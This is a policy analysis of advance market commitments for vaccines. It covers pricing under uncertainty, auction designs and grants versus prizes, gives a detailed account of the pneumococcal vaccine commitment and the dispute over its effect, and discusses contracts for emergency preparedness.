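The sponsor has to set the price without knowing most of the quantities in the investment condition. Kremer and colleagues were among the economic advisers to the commitment for the pneumococcal vaccine. That vaccine was almost ready, and the advisers had interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants, but Kremer and colleagues still found it hard to narrow the range of plausible production costs.

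Light (2005), in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, called the Center for Global Development's plan poor advice to governments and foundations. He objected that it would promise companies as much revenue as they earn from major Western drugs. A company with limited staff may need that much, because it may have to give up one of those drugs to work on a malaria vaccine. But a public institute or a manufacturer in a developing country might accept much less.

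One reply to this criticism is that paying too little can do far more harm than paying somewhat too much, because the sponsor may end up with no vaccine instead of just wasting some money. Kremer and colleagues calculated that $3.50 a dose was a better offer for the pneumococcal vaccine than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that firms would refuse. They note that this figure depends heavily on how else the sponsor could have used the savings. A refusal would also do less harm if the sponsor could return with a higher offer, although firms that expected one would have a reason to refuse the first.

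Another approach is to let firms choose between contracts. The sponsor might offer a large contract for firms with low production costs and a smaller one, with more support per dose, for firms with high costs. A low-cost firm would be tempted to claim high costs. The sponsor can discourage this by making the high-cost contract even smaller, because a low-cost firm loses more profit than a high-cost firm on each dose it does not sell. But people then receive too few doses if costs really are high. In the model by Kremer and colleagues, the best compromise often leaves a low-cost firm with some excess profit. They warn that critics who later learn the true costs may call this profit a giveaway, even if the sponsor chose well given what it knew.

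Competitive bidding can reveal costs when there are several possible suppliers. *Designing Pull Funding For A COVID-19 Vaccine* (Snyder, Hoyt and colleagues, 2020) proposed an auction in which the funder first publishes a maximum price for each possible number of winners. Each firm then states its costs. The funder accepts the largest number of firms that are all willing to take the price listed for that number, and usually pays each of them that price. Exaggerating its costs does not help a firm, because its stated cost affects whether it wins but not how much it receives.

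The paper simulated this auction for ten vaccine candidates, each with a 30% chance of success and capacity for 750 million doses a year. On average, the funder accepted nearly all ten, and about three succeeded. Each successful firm received $37.7 billion, or about $50 a dose. Given the 30% chance of success, each firm's expected award was $11.3 billion, while the average firm's expected cost was $3.1 billion. The auction therefore heavily overpaid most firms to attract those with the highest costs. This was still worthwhile by the paper's estimates, which put the net benefit at $2.8 trillion and average spending at $110 billion.

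That reasoning is weaker when an outbreak does less harm. *An Optimal Mechanism to Fund the Development of Vaccines Against Emerging Epidemics* (Snyder, Hoyt and Gouglas, 2023) extends the analysis to outbreaks causing anything from millions to trillions of dollars of harm. For a small outbreak, a sponsor has little reason to pay every firm enough to bring in the one with the highest costs.

Working out the terms also takes time. *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* points out that companies may not start work until the price and contract details are settled. Sponsors therefore have good reason to draft contracts before an emergency, when spending a few months on negotiation does little harm.

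### Specifications and better products later

If a specification has a single pass mark, a product just above it earns the full payment and one just below earns nothing. The independent committee described earlier could make exceptions, but a sponsor can also adjust the price according to how much of the specification a product meets. Chalkidou, Towse and colleagues proposed this for tuberculosis drugs in *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)* (2020). Before the adjustment, each participating country would base its price on the drug's estimated health value and on what the country could afford.

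A sliding scale gives a firm less reason to abandon a product that falls slightly short. It also gives the firm and the sponsor more to argue about, because they have to agree on the value of each feature. If a firm cannot predict how the judges will score its product, it has to decide whether to invest without knowing P. The scale therefore works best when the features are easy to measure and the contract lists the payment for each.

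The sponsor also has to decide which features to subsidise. In a response to a US biodefence agency, the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator (*BARDA RFI Response*, 2023) recommends spending more of the money on the features a vaccine would ideally have than on the minimum it must have. A firm that adapts an existing booster to a new strain may capture most of the benefit, so it needs little subsidy. Other firms can often learn from a more fundamental improvement, but its inventor is not paid for what they learn.

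By this reasoning, the sponsor should also subsidize lower transmission, one of the externalities described earlier. But the Accelerator notes that testing for it is expensive because the trials have to be much larger. If the sponsor requires proof of lower transmission, it has to add the cost of those trials to I.

Even a well-written specification may leave buyers with a mediocre first product. If the first firm to qualify can claim the whole fund, a better product that arrives two years later will earn no subsidy. The sponsor can keep part of the fund for later entrants or let countries switch, but the first firm will then expect fewer sales and need a higher price. Suppose the firm in the first example thinks there is an even chance that, after it has built its factory, a better product will take half its sales. It now expects to sell 75 million units instead of 100 million, so it needs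 about $14.70 a unit instead of $11.50.

Whether this extra cost is worthwhile depends on how hard the first product is to develop. Kremer and colleagues suggest that dividing the reward may raise the total cost considerably if nobody has yet found a vaccine. They mention that later commitments could reward better versions instead. This would protect the first firm's fund, although a new vaccine could still take that firm's later sales at the tail price. The case for keeping the fund open is stronger when several products are nearly ready, because dividing the reward no longer puts the invention at risk.

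### Doubts about whether the sponsor will pay

A firm that distrusts the sponsor will demand a higher price. Suppose the firm sees a 20% chance that the sponsor will walk away after the research succeeds but before the factory is built. In the first example, leaving aside the delay, this raises the price from $11.50 to $13.50. If the firm sees the same chance that the sponsor will walk away after the factory is built, the price is about $13.90. On 100 million units, the distrust adds $200 million or more to what the sponsor pays for a successful product. The sponsor can save this money by signing an enforceable contract.

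The contract also has to specify what happens to unspent money. In the model by Kremer and colleagues, a donor who receives the interest gains from every delay in spending the fund, even if the fund is in escrow. This cancels the incentive that a plain top-up would otherwise give the firm. A supply commitment or an all-or-nothing contract can largely avoid the problem by paying the whole subsidy quickly.

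It can also help to have one organisation provide the money and another do the buying, as the pneumococcal donors did when they left procurement to Gavi. A firm facing a single donor has a reason to build too little capacity, because scarcity makes each dose worth more to the donor, which raises the price. In the model, the firm gains less from scarcity if the purchasing agency values the vaccine less than the donors do. But such an agency might also neglect quality or delivery, which the model does not include, so this is a weak reason for choosing an indifferent buyer.

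A promise is also harder to believe if it has to last for decades. In the model, a permanent subsidy could produce as much capacity as a supply commitment, but it would depend on the donor's successors honouring it. The supply commitment uses a fund that the donor can spend within a few years.

### When grants do better, and why sponsors combine the two

A grant reduces the amount that a firm has to recover from sales. If the sponsor pays half of the $200 million research cost in the first example, the price falls from $11.50 to $7.50. Buyers and the sponsor together expect to pay about $290 million with or without the grant. Without it, they expect to pay 25% of $1.15 billion. With it, they pay $100 million at the start and expect to pay 25% of $750 million later. Grants and purchase promises therefore cost the same in the simplest case, and the choice between them depends on factors that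 this case doesn't include.

The calculation omits the cost of capital. If sales come five years after a $100 million grant and the firm's capital costs 10% a year, the grant reduces the expected payment in the fifth year by about $161 million. A government that borrowed the $100 million at 3% would owe only $116 million by then. Grants can therefore be cheaper when the work takes a long time. They also allow small firms and universities to take part when they cannot finance the research themselves.

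The simple case also assumes that the sponsor knows each firm's chance of success. For example, two laboratories might each need $10 million, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 5%. If the sponsor cannot tell them apart and offers grants of $10 million each, both will accept, and the sponsor will spend $20 million for a 52.5% chance of at least one success. A $20 million prize will attract only the better laboratory, giving a 50% chance of success at an expected cost of $10 million.

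Grants become cheaper if the sponsor wants both laboratories to try. The prize would have to be $200 million to attract the weaker one, and the sponsor would expect to pay $110 million in all, compared with $20 million in grants. Sayed and Snyder prove a general version of this result for cases where only each firm knows its own costs and chance of success. When a sponsor uses only one kind of funding, prizes are cheaper if there are many firms or if a modest chance of success is enough, while grants are cheaper if there are few firms or if the sponsor needs success to be very likely.

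Sayed and Snyder also find that the cheapest mixture almost always includes some payment for success. A small success payment attracts firms with better odds at little extra cost. As the payment grows, it increasingly overpays the firms most likely to succeed, so adding a grant is often cheaper than raising the payment further. These results hold even without fraud or wasted effort by grant recipients. If those are serious risks, as in the malaria programme Kremer described, success payments have a further advantage.

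A sponsor can also combine grants with an AMC, first paying for laboratory work and small trials through grants and then promising to buy whatever passes the final test. Kremer and colleagues present AMCs as a supplement to direct research funding, and Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, also conclude that AMCs need to be combined with other kinds of funding.

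The mixture is particularly useful when a firm has to build a factory before it knows whether its product works. In the first example, having to do so raised the price to $16. If the sponsor reimburses 85% of the factory, as in Athey and colleagues' example, the price falls to $10.90, and the firm still risks $22.5 million of its own money on the factory. Bown, Snyder and Staiger (2022) study a similar arrangement, in which a government adds a capacity subsidy to its purchase price without knowing the firm's costs.

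Athey, Kremer, Snyder and Tabarrok proposed a mixture of this kind for COVID-19 vaccines in the *New York Times* in May 2020, in an article excerpted in Hot Air's *In the race for a vaccine, we must go big. Really big* (2020). The fund would buy 300 million courses at $100 each, or $30 billion in total, if firms produced them by a deadline. It would also reimburse part of the cost of building capacity. If several vaccines succeeded, the fund could choose among them based on how well they worked, how soon enough doses would be available and which groups they suited. This would encourage firms to exceed the minimum specification, but it would leave them less certain of a sale than a commitment that accepted every qualifying product.

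## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment and the dispute over its effect

The pneumococcal vaccine AMC is the fullest test of an AMC so far. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Italy promised $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the foundation $50 million each. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year.

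The donors picked a product that was close to market. Rich countries already had a vaccine against seven strains of the bacterium. Two newer vaccines, later sold by the British company GSK and the American company Pfizer, were in late-stage trials. They covered ten and thirteen strains respectively, including those common in developing countries. The donors could therefore be fairly confident that a vaccine would work, but not that anyone would make enough of it for poor countries.

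### The terms of the offer

The donors, the World Bank and Gavi settled the legal terms in June 2009. Each participating manufacturer had to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at a tail price of no more than $3.50 a dose. The combined target was 200 million doses a year, and each firm earned a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the target. Gavi's *How it works* gives the example of a firm that offers 50 million doses a year, 25% of the target, and receives $375 million. The fund paid this money as a top-up of $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the firm's doses, so the firm earned $7.00 on each of those doses and at most $3.50 on each later one.

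Under the supply commitment rule described earlier, a firm earned $7.50 in top-ups for each dose of yearly supply it committed to. A firm that committed to 30 million doses a year and sold them all would collect its whole subsidy in a little over two years.

The $1.5 billion paid only for top-ups. Gavi paid the tail price from its general funds, and the country using the vaccine contributed 20 cents a dose, according to Kremer and colleagues. By the end of 2019 the vaccine had cost $4.2 billion, of which the commitment's fund had supplied $1.24 billion, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for that year. Gavi's ordinary budget therefore paid more than two-thirds of the cost, which makes it harder to say how much the commitment itself achieved.

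The terms left most of the demand risk with the suppliers. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* describes a standard guarantee covering 20% of the contracted doses in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. Beyond that, a supplier sold only what countries ordered. The 73 eligible countries could introduce the new vaccine only if they already gave at least 70% of infants the routine vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. In 2013 Gavi took on more of the risk in exchange for a discount. It guaranteed payment of the tail price on 80% of Pfizer's contracted doses from 2013 to 2015, and Pfizer lowered that price in two steps from $3.50 to $3.30, including for the remaining doses in its older contracts.

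Suppliers had good reason to believe they would receive the top-ups. The World Bank held the donors' money and promised to pay on schedule even if a donor paid late or defaulted. An independent committee decided which vaccines met the specification, including its requirements for strains and packaging.

### Ten years of contracts

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, bought the vaccines for Gavi. It received four offers after its first call in September 2009, but WHO had accepted only GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines for quality review, so only those two firms won contracts. Three more rounds brought in no other supplier. The Serum Institute of India, a large maker of low-cost vaccines, passed WHO's review in December 2019 and signed the last contract in June 2020.

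| Signed | Supplier | Doses a year | Share of the fund | Top-ups | Tail price at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 million | 15% | $225 million | $3.50 |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | 15% | $225 million | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 million | 9% | $135 million | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | 9% | $135 million | $3.50 |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | 12% | $180 million | $3.40 |
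| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | 13% | $195 million | $3.40 |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | 9.5% | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute | 10 million | 5% | $75 million | $2.00 |

The contracts add up to 175 million doses a year, or 1.75 billion in all. They used $1.31 billion of the fund, leaving $187.5 million. Usher (2020) reported in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* that the donors moved all the remaining money to a new fund for COVID-19 two days after the Serum Institute signed.

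UNICEF's orders rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to a peak of 164 million in 2016. They were 161 million in 2019 and fell to 139 million in 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations (2021). Orders over the eleven years totaled about 1.16 billion doses. By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. In 2018 it reached 48% of the target children in all 73 countries, up from 1% in 2010. Coverage was 78% in the countries that had introduced it before 2017. India largely explains the gap between the two figures, because it has far more children than any other eligible country but did not start using the vaccine until 2017, and then only in some states.

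A vaccine programme of this size undoubtedly saved many lives, but people dispute how much of it would have happened without the commitment. A commitment might help create a product, lead firms to build more capacity for it, or speed its adoption, and the pneumococcal evidence is very different for each of these effects.

### Whether it produced new vaccines

Donald Light, the sociologist who objected to the malaria plan, and the economist Andrew Farlow were early critics of purchase commitments. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) later campaigned against the prices paid under the pneumococcal commitment. Critics often objected to the choice of pneumococcus on the grounds that the vaccines already existed, or nearly did, so donors were rewarding companies for research they had already done.

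The critics are right about the facts. Gavi hired the Boston Consulting Group to do the first of two evaluations, and the consultants interviewed 57 people and read more than a hundred documents. Their report, *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), concludes that the commitment did very little to speed up research. Before the commitment existed, the makers of both vaccines already expected them to arrive when they did.

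Defenders such as Kremer and colleagues reply that the donors were paying for capacity rather than invention. The consultants agree that the people involved understood this when they chose pneumococcus. But the first of the commitment's official objectives, as Gavi still listed them in 2019, was to accelerate the development of suitable vaccines, so the critics had reason to judge it by that standard.

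Gavi also points out that the new vaccines reached poorer countries a year after rich ones, when the usual delay is about ten years (Gavi (2020), in a paper for its board). The short delay is little evidence of an effect on invention, and better evidence of faster uptake. The older seven-strain vaccine had taken nine years to reach the same countries, but its successors covered the right strains from the start and appeared just as donors were ready to pay for them.

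The commitment could have had more influence on firms whose vaccines were years from completion. Some of its supporters hoped it would bring in a third manufacturer, but it had not done so by 2015. Firms with early candidates had run into technical and regulatory trouble, in some cases despite grants. The Serum Institute eventually produced a vaccine, but the Gates Foundation had helped pay for its development. Kremer and colleagues think the money reserved for later entrants may also have encouraged the firm. Nobody can tell how much the grant and the commitment each contributed.

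The commitment probably did contribute to one smaller innovation. GSK and Pfizer both developed four-dose vials, which reduce the need for refrigerated storage, specifically for Gavi's countries. The consultants attribute this to the new market.

### Capacity and the wait for a third supplier

The evidence on capacity is better. According to the Boston Consulting Group, GSK and Pfizer had planned or begun some expansion before the commitment, mainly to serve richer markets, and both then decided to expand further for Gavi's countries. The top-up brought revenue forward, and the prospect of large, lasting orders let them spread their costs over more doses. This conclusion relies partly on interviews with people who had a stake in the scheme, but it is consistent with the terms, under which a firm could earn more of the fund only by committing to supply more.

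Supply still fell short, especially in 2012 and 2013, and some countries had to postpone their programmes. This was partly because UNICEF deliberately ordered less in each of the first four rounds than it forecast countries would eventually need, to keep money available for new suppliers. The fund was still 70% unallocated after the first round and 52% unallocated after the second. The consultants conclude that GSK and Pfizer expanded less aggressively than they might have if UNICEF had offered them the full amount.

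This bears on another complaint, that competition came too late. Gavi had only two suppliers for ten years. Defenders can answer that the sponsors tried harder than most buyers to attract a third, and that the vaccine is difficult to make. An Indian company, Panacea Biotec, had registered for the scheme by 2010 and still had no approved vaccine at the end of 2019. But children missed vaccinations during the shortages while the sponsors held money in reserve that could have bought more supply. In return for holding it, the sponsors got a contract with the Serum Institute for 10 million doses a year.

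Kremer and colleagues expect most of the benefit of the Serum Institute's entry to come from competition in countries outside Gavi's programme and in Gavi's own market after the commitment ends. That may take time. Gavi warned in its report for 2019 that a new manufacturer may be able to offer its lowest price only once it sells large volumes, while countries may not switch to it until the price is low. It suggested contracts that would relieve new suppliers of some of the demand risk. Gavi did not expect the next manufacturers to win WHO approval until 2021 or 2022, and by then the reserve meant to attract them had gone to COVID-19.

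Giving all the money to the two firms that had nearly finished would probably have produced more doses in the early years, when countries were short of them. Whether it would have been cheaper in the long run depends on how much prices fall as more firms enter.

### The comparison with rotavirus vaccine

The main evidence that the commitment sped up adoption comes from Kremer and colleagues, who compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Gavi helped countries buy both vaccines over roughly the same period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC.

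The paper measured coverage as the percentage of children who had received the last scheduled dose by the recommended age, using yearly estimates from WHO and UNICEF. For each vaccine, it divided coverage in the 73 Gavi countries by worldwide coverage. A ratio of 1 means that children in Gavi countries are as likely to receive the vaccine as children worldwide. The paper then counted years from each vaccine's first introduction, which it took to be 2008 for pneumococcus and 2006 for rotavirus. On that timeline, the ratio for pneumococcal vaccine reached 1 almost five years sooner than the ratio for rotavirus vaccine.

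To turn this into a number of children, they asked what would have happened if pneumococcal vaccine had followed the rotavirus path:

extra children immunised = sum over years 2 to 10 of (r_p − r_r) × W × N

Here r_p and r_r are the ratios for the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines in a given year, W is worldwide pneumococcal coverage, and N is the number of children under one in Gavi countries. Suppose the ratios are 0.9 and 0.5, worldwide coverage is 40%, and there are 80 million infants. The number of extra children immunised that year would be (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.4 × 80 million, or 12.8 million.

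With the real figures, the sum is 67 million children. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, the gain is a little over 12 million years of healthy life. The formula holds world coverage fixed, but slower adoption in Gavi countries would have lowered that too, so the estimate is slightly conservative on this point.

The result depends heavily on whether the rotavirus vaccine is a fair comparison. Kremer and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose it from six vaccines that were spreading at around that time. They ruled out three because they were not new, and the yellow fever vaccine because many rich countries do not use it. They also ruled out the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, because it goes to older children, who are harder to reach.

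The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, commissioned reviews of the paper from David Manheim, Dan Tortorice and Joel Tan. Reinstein (2023) introduced the reviews in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. All three were broadly positive. Tortorice wanted further work with other comparisons. Tan tried three and found that the result held up, because the alternatives had spread even more slowly than rotavirus vaccine.

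The spreadsheet *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment* compares coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine with coverage of three others. In the 54 countries that Gavi was then supporting, coverage over the first twelve years averaged 49% for pneumococcal vaccine, 12% for rotavirus, 9% for yellow fever and 2% for HPV. A weighted average of the last three suggests that pneumococcal coverage would have been 11% without the commitment. This implies a gain of 38 percentage points, or 37 using rotavirus alone. The two results are close partly because the weights favour rotavirus as the most similar case.

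The Boston Consulting Group found the same pattern in the number of countries that introduced each vaccine. In the first six years, 53 Gavi countries introduced pneumococcal vaccine, while 19 introduced rotavirus vaccine and 19 introduced the vaccine against Hib, another bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis.

These comparisons show that pneumococcal vaccine spread unusually fast, but they cannot show that the commitment was the reason, because other influences also set the vaccine apart. The consultants list several, including campaigns that had made governments aware of the disease, a strong WHO recommendation before the commitment began, and Gavi's own spending on the vaccine. To the extent that these helped pneumococcal vaccine more than rotavirus vaccine, the comparison overstates the commitment's effect. Adding more vaccines to the comparison does not remove this problem.

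The choice of starting year also matters. Rich countries had been using the seven-strain vaccine for years by 2008, and counting from its introduction would make the pneumococcal rollout look much slower. Starting in 2008 is defensible because the older vaccine suited poor countries less well. But by then doctors and health ministries had had years to learn what a pneumococcal vaccine could do, an advantage that rotavirus vaccine lacked in 2006.

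Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a valid counterfactual, and that nobody knows when poor countries would have got the vaccine, or at what price, without the commitment. Their one piece of evidence linking the faster uptake to capacity is that shortages were worse for rotavirus vaccine, which had no AMC, than for pneumococcal vaccine. This suggests that firms expanded capacity more slowly without an AMC. Countries cannot use doses that have not been made, so some of the difference in uptake probably comes from the way the commitment paid for supply.

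The commitment may also have held back uptake by requiring a 20-cent contribution from countries. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping it would have been worthwhile if this had raised the number of children vaccinated by about 5%, even if donors had very good alternative uses for the money. India alone could have added about 53% to the programme by 2018 if it had used the vaccine as widely as the Hib vaccine. Making the vaccine free would therefore have been worth the cost if it had created even a 9% chance of bringing India in.

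### The 700,000 lives

The most quoted result of the pneumococcal commitment is that it saved 700,000 lives. That is an estimate for the vaccine, not for the commitment. In Gavi's annual report it is a projection of the deaths that vaccination in its countries would prevent through 2020. Kremer and colleagues likewise attribute the 700,000 to the introduction of the vaccine. (It is a coincidence that WHO's estimate of yearly deaths before the programme was about the same.)

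The commitment's own effect depends on how many of the vaccinated children would have gone unvaccinated without it. Kremer and colleagues count 143 million immunisations by 2018, and Gavi counts 184 million children. If the rotavirus comparison is exactly right, the commitment was responsible for 67 million of them, which is between a third and a half, depending on the count used. In the same proportion, it would have saved roughly 250,000 to 330,000 lives. If other influences explain most of the difference between the two vaccines, the true figure is much lower.

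Estimates of the vaccine's own effect have also come down. The donors originally hoped to prevent seven million deaths by 2030. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group put the expected total at just over three million, and the number already prevented at 230,000 to 290,000. The programme was largely on track in reaching children, but researchers had revised down the number of deaths that pneumococcus causes, which lowered the estimates. Tan similarly pointed out that the figure of 12 million years of healthy life rests on an older estimate of the harm from a disease that was already declining in poor countries.

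Even a small effect might have justified the money. At the programme's initial prices, the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for about $83, which is very cheap. Kremer and colleagues therefore argue that the commitment was worthwhile if it had even a small chance of speeding up adoption. The Boston Consulting Group thought that too many influences overlapped for anyone to calculate a meaningful return on the $1.5 billion. A rough estimate of the cost depends heavily on how much of the health gain the commitment caused. If it caused all 12 million years of healthy life saved, the $1.24 billion in top-ups paid by 2019 comes to about $100 per year of healthy life, and the extra doses at the tail price add about $60. If it caused only a tenth of them, the total is about $1,100.

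Kremer and colleagues count a health programme as highly cost-effective if it saves a year of healthy life for less than the average yearly income per person, which was $1,638 in Gavi countries when the scheme began. The commitment meets that standard even if it gets only a tenth of the credit. It would not meet the older $100 standard that Kremer applied to malaria vaccines, even if it got all the credit. The claim that a small chance of success was enough therefore holds only if donors could not have put the money to much better use.

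### Whether the firms were overpaid

MSF's main complaint is the price. The MSF Access Campaign (2020) argues that the $3.50 ceiling could have been lower if manufacturers had disclosed more about their costs and the designers had included more people with industry experience. It adds that GSK and Pfizer had cut their prices by only about 15% in a decade, and that countries might be unable to afford the vaccine once they lost Gavi's support.

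Defenders reply that the lowest price a firm will accept is higher than its manufacturing cost. The top-up might not have covered the whole cost of new capacity, and a firm might have feared that a low price for Gavi would lead richer customers to demand one too. Kremer and colleagues also note that Gavi paid far less than other buyers. Lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more a dose, and the US government paid $137. Those prices show that Gavi got a large discount, but a larger one might still have been available.

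The defenders concede much of that point. Pfizer and GSK accepted the same terms, although one probably had much higher costs, and both kept supplying the vaccine after prices fell. Kremer and colleagues infer that at least one of them would probably have taken part for less. The firms' own statements were a poor guide to what they would accept. When MSF campaigned for lower prices in the mid-2010s, Pfizer said it was already selling below cost and GSK said its price barely covered its costs. GSK then cut its price to $3.05 from 2017, and Pfizer cut the price of its four-dose vial to $2.90 by 2019.

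GSK and Pfizer contracted to supply 1.65 billion doses, so each 50 cents on the tail price is worth about $825 million, more than half of the original fund. The earlier argument for paying generously depends on what else the money could have bought. In their appendix, Kremer and colleagues calculate that if the next best health programme costs $1,638 for a year of healthy life, an offer of $2.00 is better than $3.50 only if the chance of refusal is below 1.5%. If the next best programme costs $150, the lower offer is better as long as the chance of refusal is below 25%. Donors with good alternatives could therefore reasonably have bargained harder.

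Gavi now advertises a price of $2.00, which its *Pneumococcal AMC* describes as 43% below the starting price. But that is the Serum Institute's price, and its contract covers less than 6% of the yearly doses that suppliers committed to provide under the scheme. Most doses cost around $3 or more.

The ceiling also applies only to doses under contract. At the end of 2019 Gavi forecast that its countries would need more than 200 million doses in 2025, of which the existing contracts would supply 19 million. The Serum Institute's contract adds 10 million a year until 2029. Buyers have to agree new terms for the rest, so what countries pay in the mid-2020s depends much more on competition among manufacturers than on the price that GSK and Pfizer accepted in 2010.

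## Commitments for emergencies that may never happen

The makers of pneumococcal vaccine knew that millions of children would need it every year. A firm that keeps a spare vaccine plant, or develops a drug against a virus that has not yet infected anyone, cannot know whether anyone will need its product. If a commitment pays only for doses that people use in a disaster, the firm earns nothing unless the disaster happens and the product works.

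The investment condition therefore contains two chances. Suppose a firm spends C a year on staying ready. If h is the yearly chance of a disaster and p is the chance that the product works against it, the firm breaks even when the payment in the disaster, R, satisfies

h × p × R = C

The hypothetical plant described earlier costs $50 million a year, and the yearly chance of a disaster is 2%. If the product is sure to work, R has to be $2.5 billion. The firm would otherwise earn $1 billion from the disaster, so the sponsor has to add $1.5 billion. If there is a 20% chance that the plant is the wrong kind for the disease that arrives, R rises to about $3.1 billion.

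Research raises the price further, because the firm spends the money at the start and may wait decades to recover it. If capital costs the firm r a year, a dollar received when the disaster comes is worth h/(h + r) today. With h at 2% and r at 10%, that is about 17 cents, so a firm that spends $200 million on research needs to receive $1.2 billion when the disaster comes to recover it. For a government that borrows at 3%, the same promise costs $480 million in present value. The government could save more than half of this by paying the $200 million as soon as the research succeeded.

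The Market Shaping Accelerator's policy memo *Advance Market Commitment for Broad-Spectrum Antivirals* (2024) describes two further problems for drugs. First, the patent may expire before any disaster comes. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, there is about a two in three chance that none happens in 20 years. Second, a drug that stops an outbreak in its first weeks sells far fewer doses than one that arrives when millions of people are ill, so a payment per dose rewards the later, less useful drug more.

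### Why a government might not pay

Once the disaster comes, the government owes $2.5 billion for a plant whose upkeep the firm has already paid for. This is the hold-up problem again, and rare disasters make it worse in three ways. The politicians who made the promise may have retired long ago. The whole sum falls due when the government has many other urgent bills. And if the disaster comes in the plant's second year, the firm collects $2.5 billion after spending $100 million, and voters will see only the profit, even though it is a fair reward for the odds the firm accepted.

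Suppose the firm thinks the government is equally likely to pay the full sum or only the usual $1 billion. The government then has to promise $4 billion for the firm to expect $2.5 billion on average. But the government would be even more tempted to cut a $4 billion bill, so a larger promise may only make the firm more doubtful.

### Four contracts for the same plant

A sponsor can shrink the payment in the disaster by paying at other times.

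| Contract | What the firm receives in the example | Who loses money if no disaster comes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only in the disaster | $2.5 billion, including $1 billion of ordinary sales | Firm | The government may refuse to pay |
| Capacity reservation | $30 million a year, plus $1 billion of sales in a disaster | Government | The plant may fail when people need it |
| Stockpile purchase | The price of the stock, each time it expires | Government | The stock may not suit the disaster |
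| Purchase on a trigger | $500 million at each declared emergency, if these come once in ten years | Firm before the trigger, government after it | False alarms and late calls |

Under a capacity reservation, the firm expects $20 million a year from disaster sales, so a fee of $30 million covers the rest of its costs. The firm doesn't have to trust a promise about the distant future, because if the government stops paying, the firm can close the plant and lose at most a few months' upkeep. The government then loses its protection, and may not notice until the next disaster.

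The firm may also collect the fee and neglect the plant. Emergent BioSolutions, an American company, had contracts to keep vaccine capacity in reserve, but during COVID-19 it failed to deliver Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of contamination. Glennerster and colleagues suggest encouraging firms to make other vaccines in the reserved plant, so that the equipment and staff stay ready and the buyer can see that they are.

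Some governments already pay such fees. In 2022, Germany signed contracts with five manufacturers to maintain vaccine production capacity that they could activate quickly, as Glennerster and colleagues report in their later chapter. The United States spends about $308 million a year on a pandemic influenza programme that develops new products and sustains domestic vaccine manufacturing, including a year-round supply of the eggs used to grow some flu vaccines.

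A stockpile is ready on the first day, and the government can inspect what it has bought. But the government has to know the threat in advance and buy again whenever the stock expires. A stockpile that lasts five years costs less than the $50 million-a-year plant only if filling it costs less than $250 million. Stockpiles therefore suit known diseases for which a modest number of doses could contain an outbreak. One example is the global mpox vaccine stockpile that began in 2026, described in Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world*.

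In a purchase on a trigger, the buyer signs a contract in advance to buy a fixed quantity once an agreed event occurs, even if the outbreak then fades. If the trigger event has a 10% yearly chance, the firm needs only $500 million each time, because the trigger occurs five times as often as a disaster. The government's expected cost is still $50 million a year. Smaller, more frequent payments are easier for a government to honour, and each one gives firms some evidence that the government will honour the next.

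Under this contract, the supplier may be the one that wants to back out, because in a real disaster it would have to sell for $500 million a product that would otherwise earn it $1 billion. Similarly, Thornton and colleagues argue that if only one or two COVID-19 vaccines had succeeded, desperate buyers would probably have offered far more than the contract prices. The supplier's government may also restrict exports, as India and some European Union countries did with vaccines. Glennerster and colleagues suggest that small countries can more credibly promise not to seize exports, since they need fewer doses for their own people.

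### Who declares the emergency

If the buyer decides when an emergency has begun, it can avoid paying by delaying the declaration. If the supplier decides, it would have an incentive to declare one at every cluster of cases. Some contracts therefore take effect when WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, a decision that neither side controls.

Before the 2009 swine flu pandemic, 16 European Union countries had similar agreements, and manufacturers had set aside capacity to fulfil them. According to Thornton and colleagues, the first manufacturers could supply vaccine about three months after the WHO declaration. The contracts worked for the countries that held them, but left too little capacity for WHO and countries without contracts, at least in the first year.

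A WHO declaration is an imperfect trigger because a buyer may not need a particular product in every outbreak the WHO declares an emergency. It may also come too late for a drug meant to stop a disease from spreading. A contract could use a count of cases or deaths instead, which leaves less room for argument. But countries that test few people report few cases, and a dangerous outbreak might not reach the threshold until it was already hard to contain.

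How early officials should place the order depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that in the invented example a false alarm wastes the $500 million order, and a month's delay in a real disaster loses $2 billion of the $20 billion benefit. Officials can order now or wait a month to be sure. If π is the chance that the threat is real, waiting loses π × $2 billion on average, while ordering now wastes (1 − π) × $500 million. The two are equal when π is 20%, so officials should order as soon as they think the chance is above 20%.

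Officials who follow this rule will often be wrong. Demand for Ebola products collapsed after buyers had signed purchase agreements, as it did for the Zika tests. Thornton and colleagues still think buying too much is generally better than buying too little. But a wasted order, like an unused stockpile, embarrasses officials more than a delay does, so they have a reason to wait too long. South Korea was unusual in expanding testing when it had four confirmed cases.

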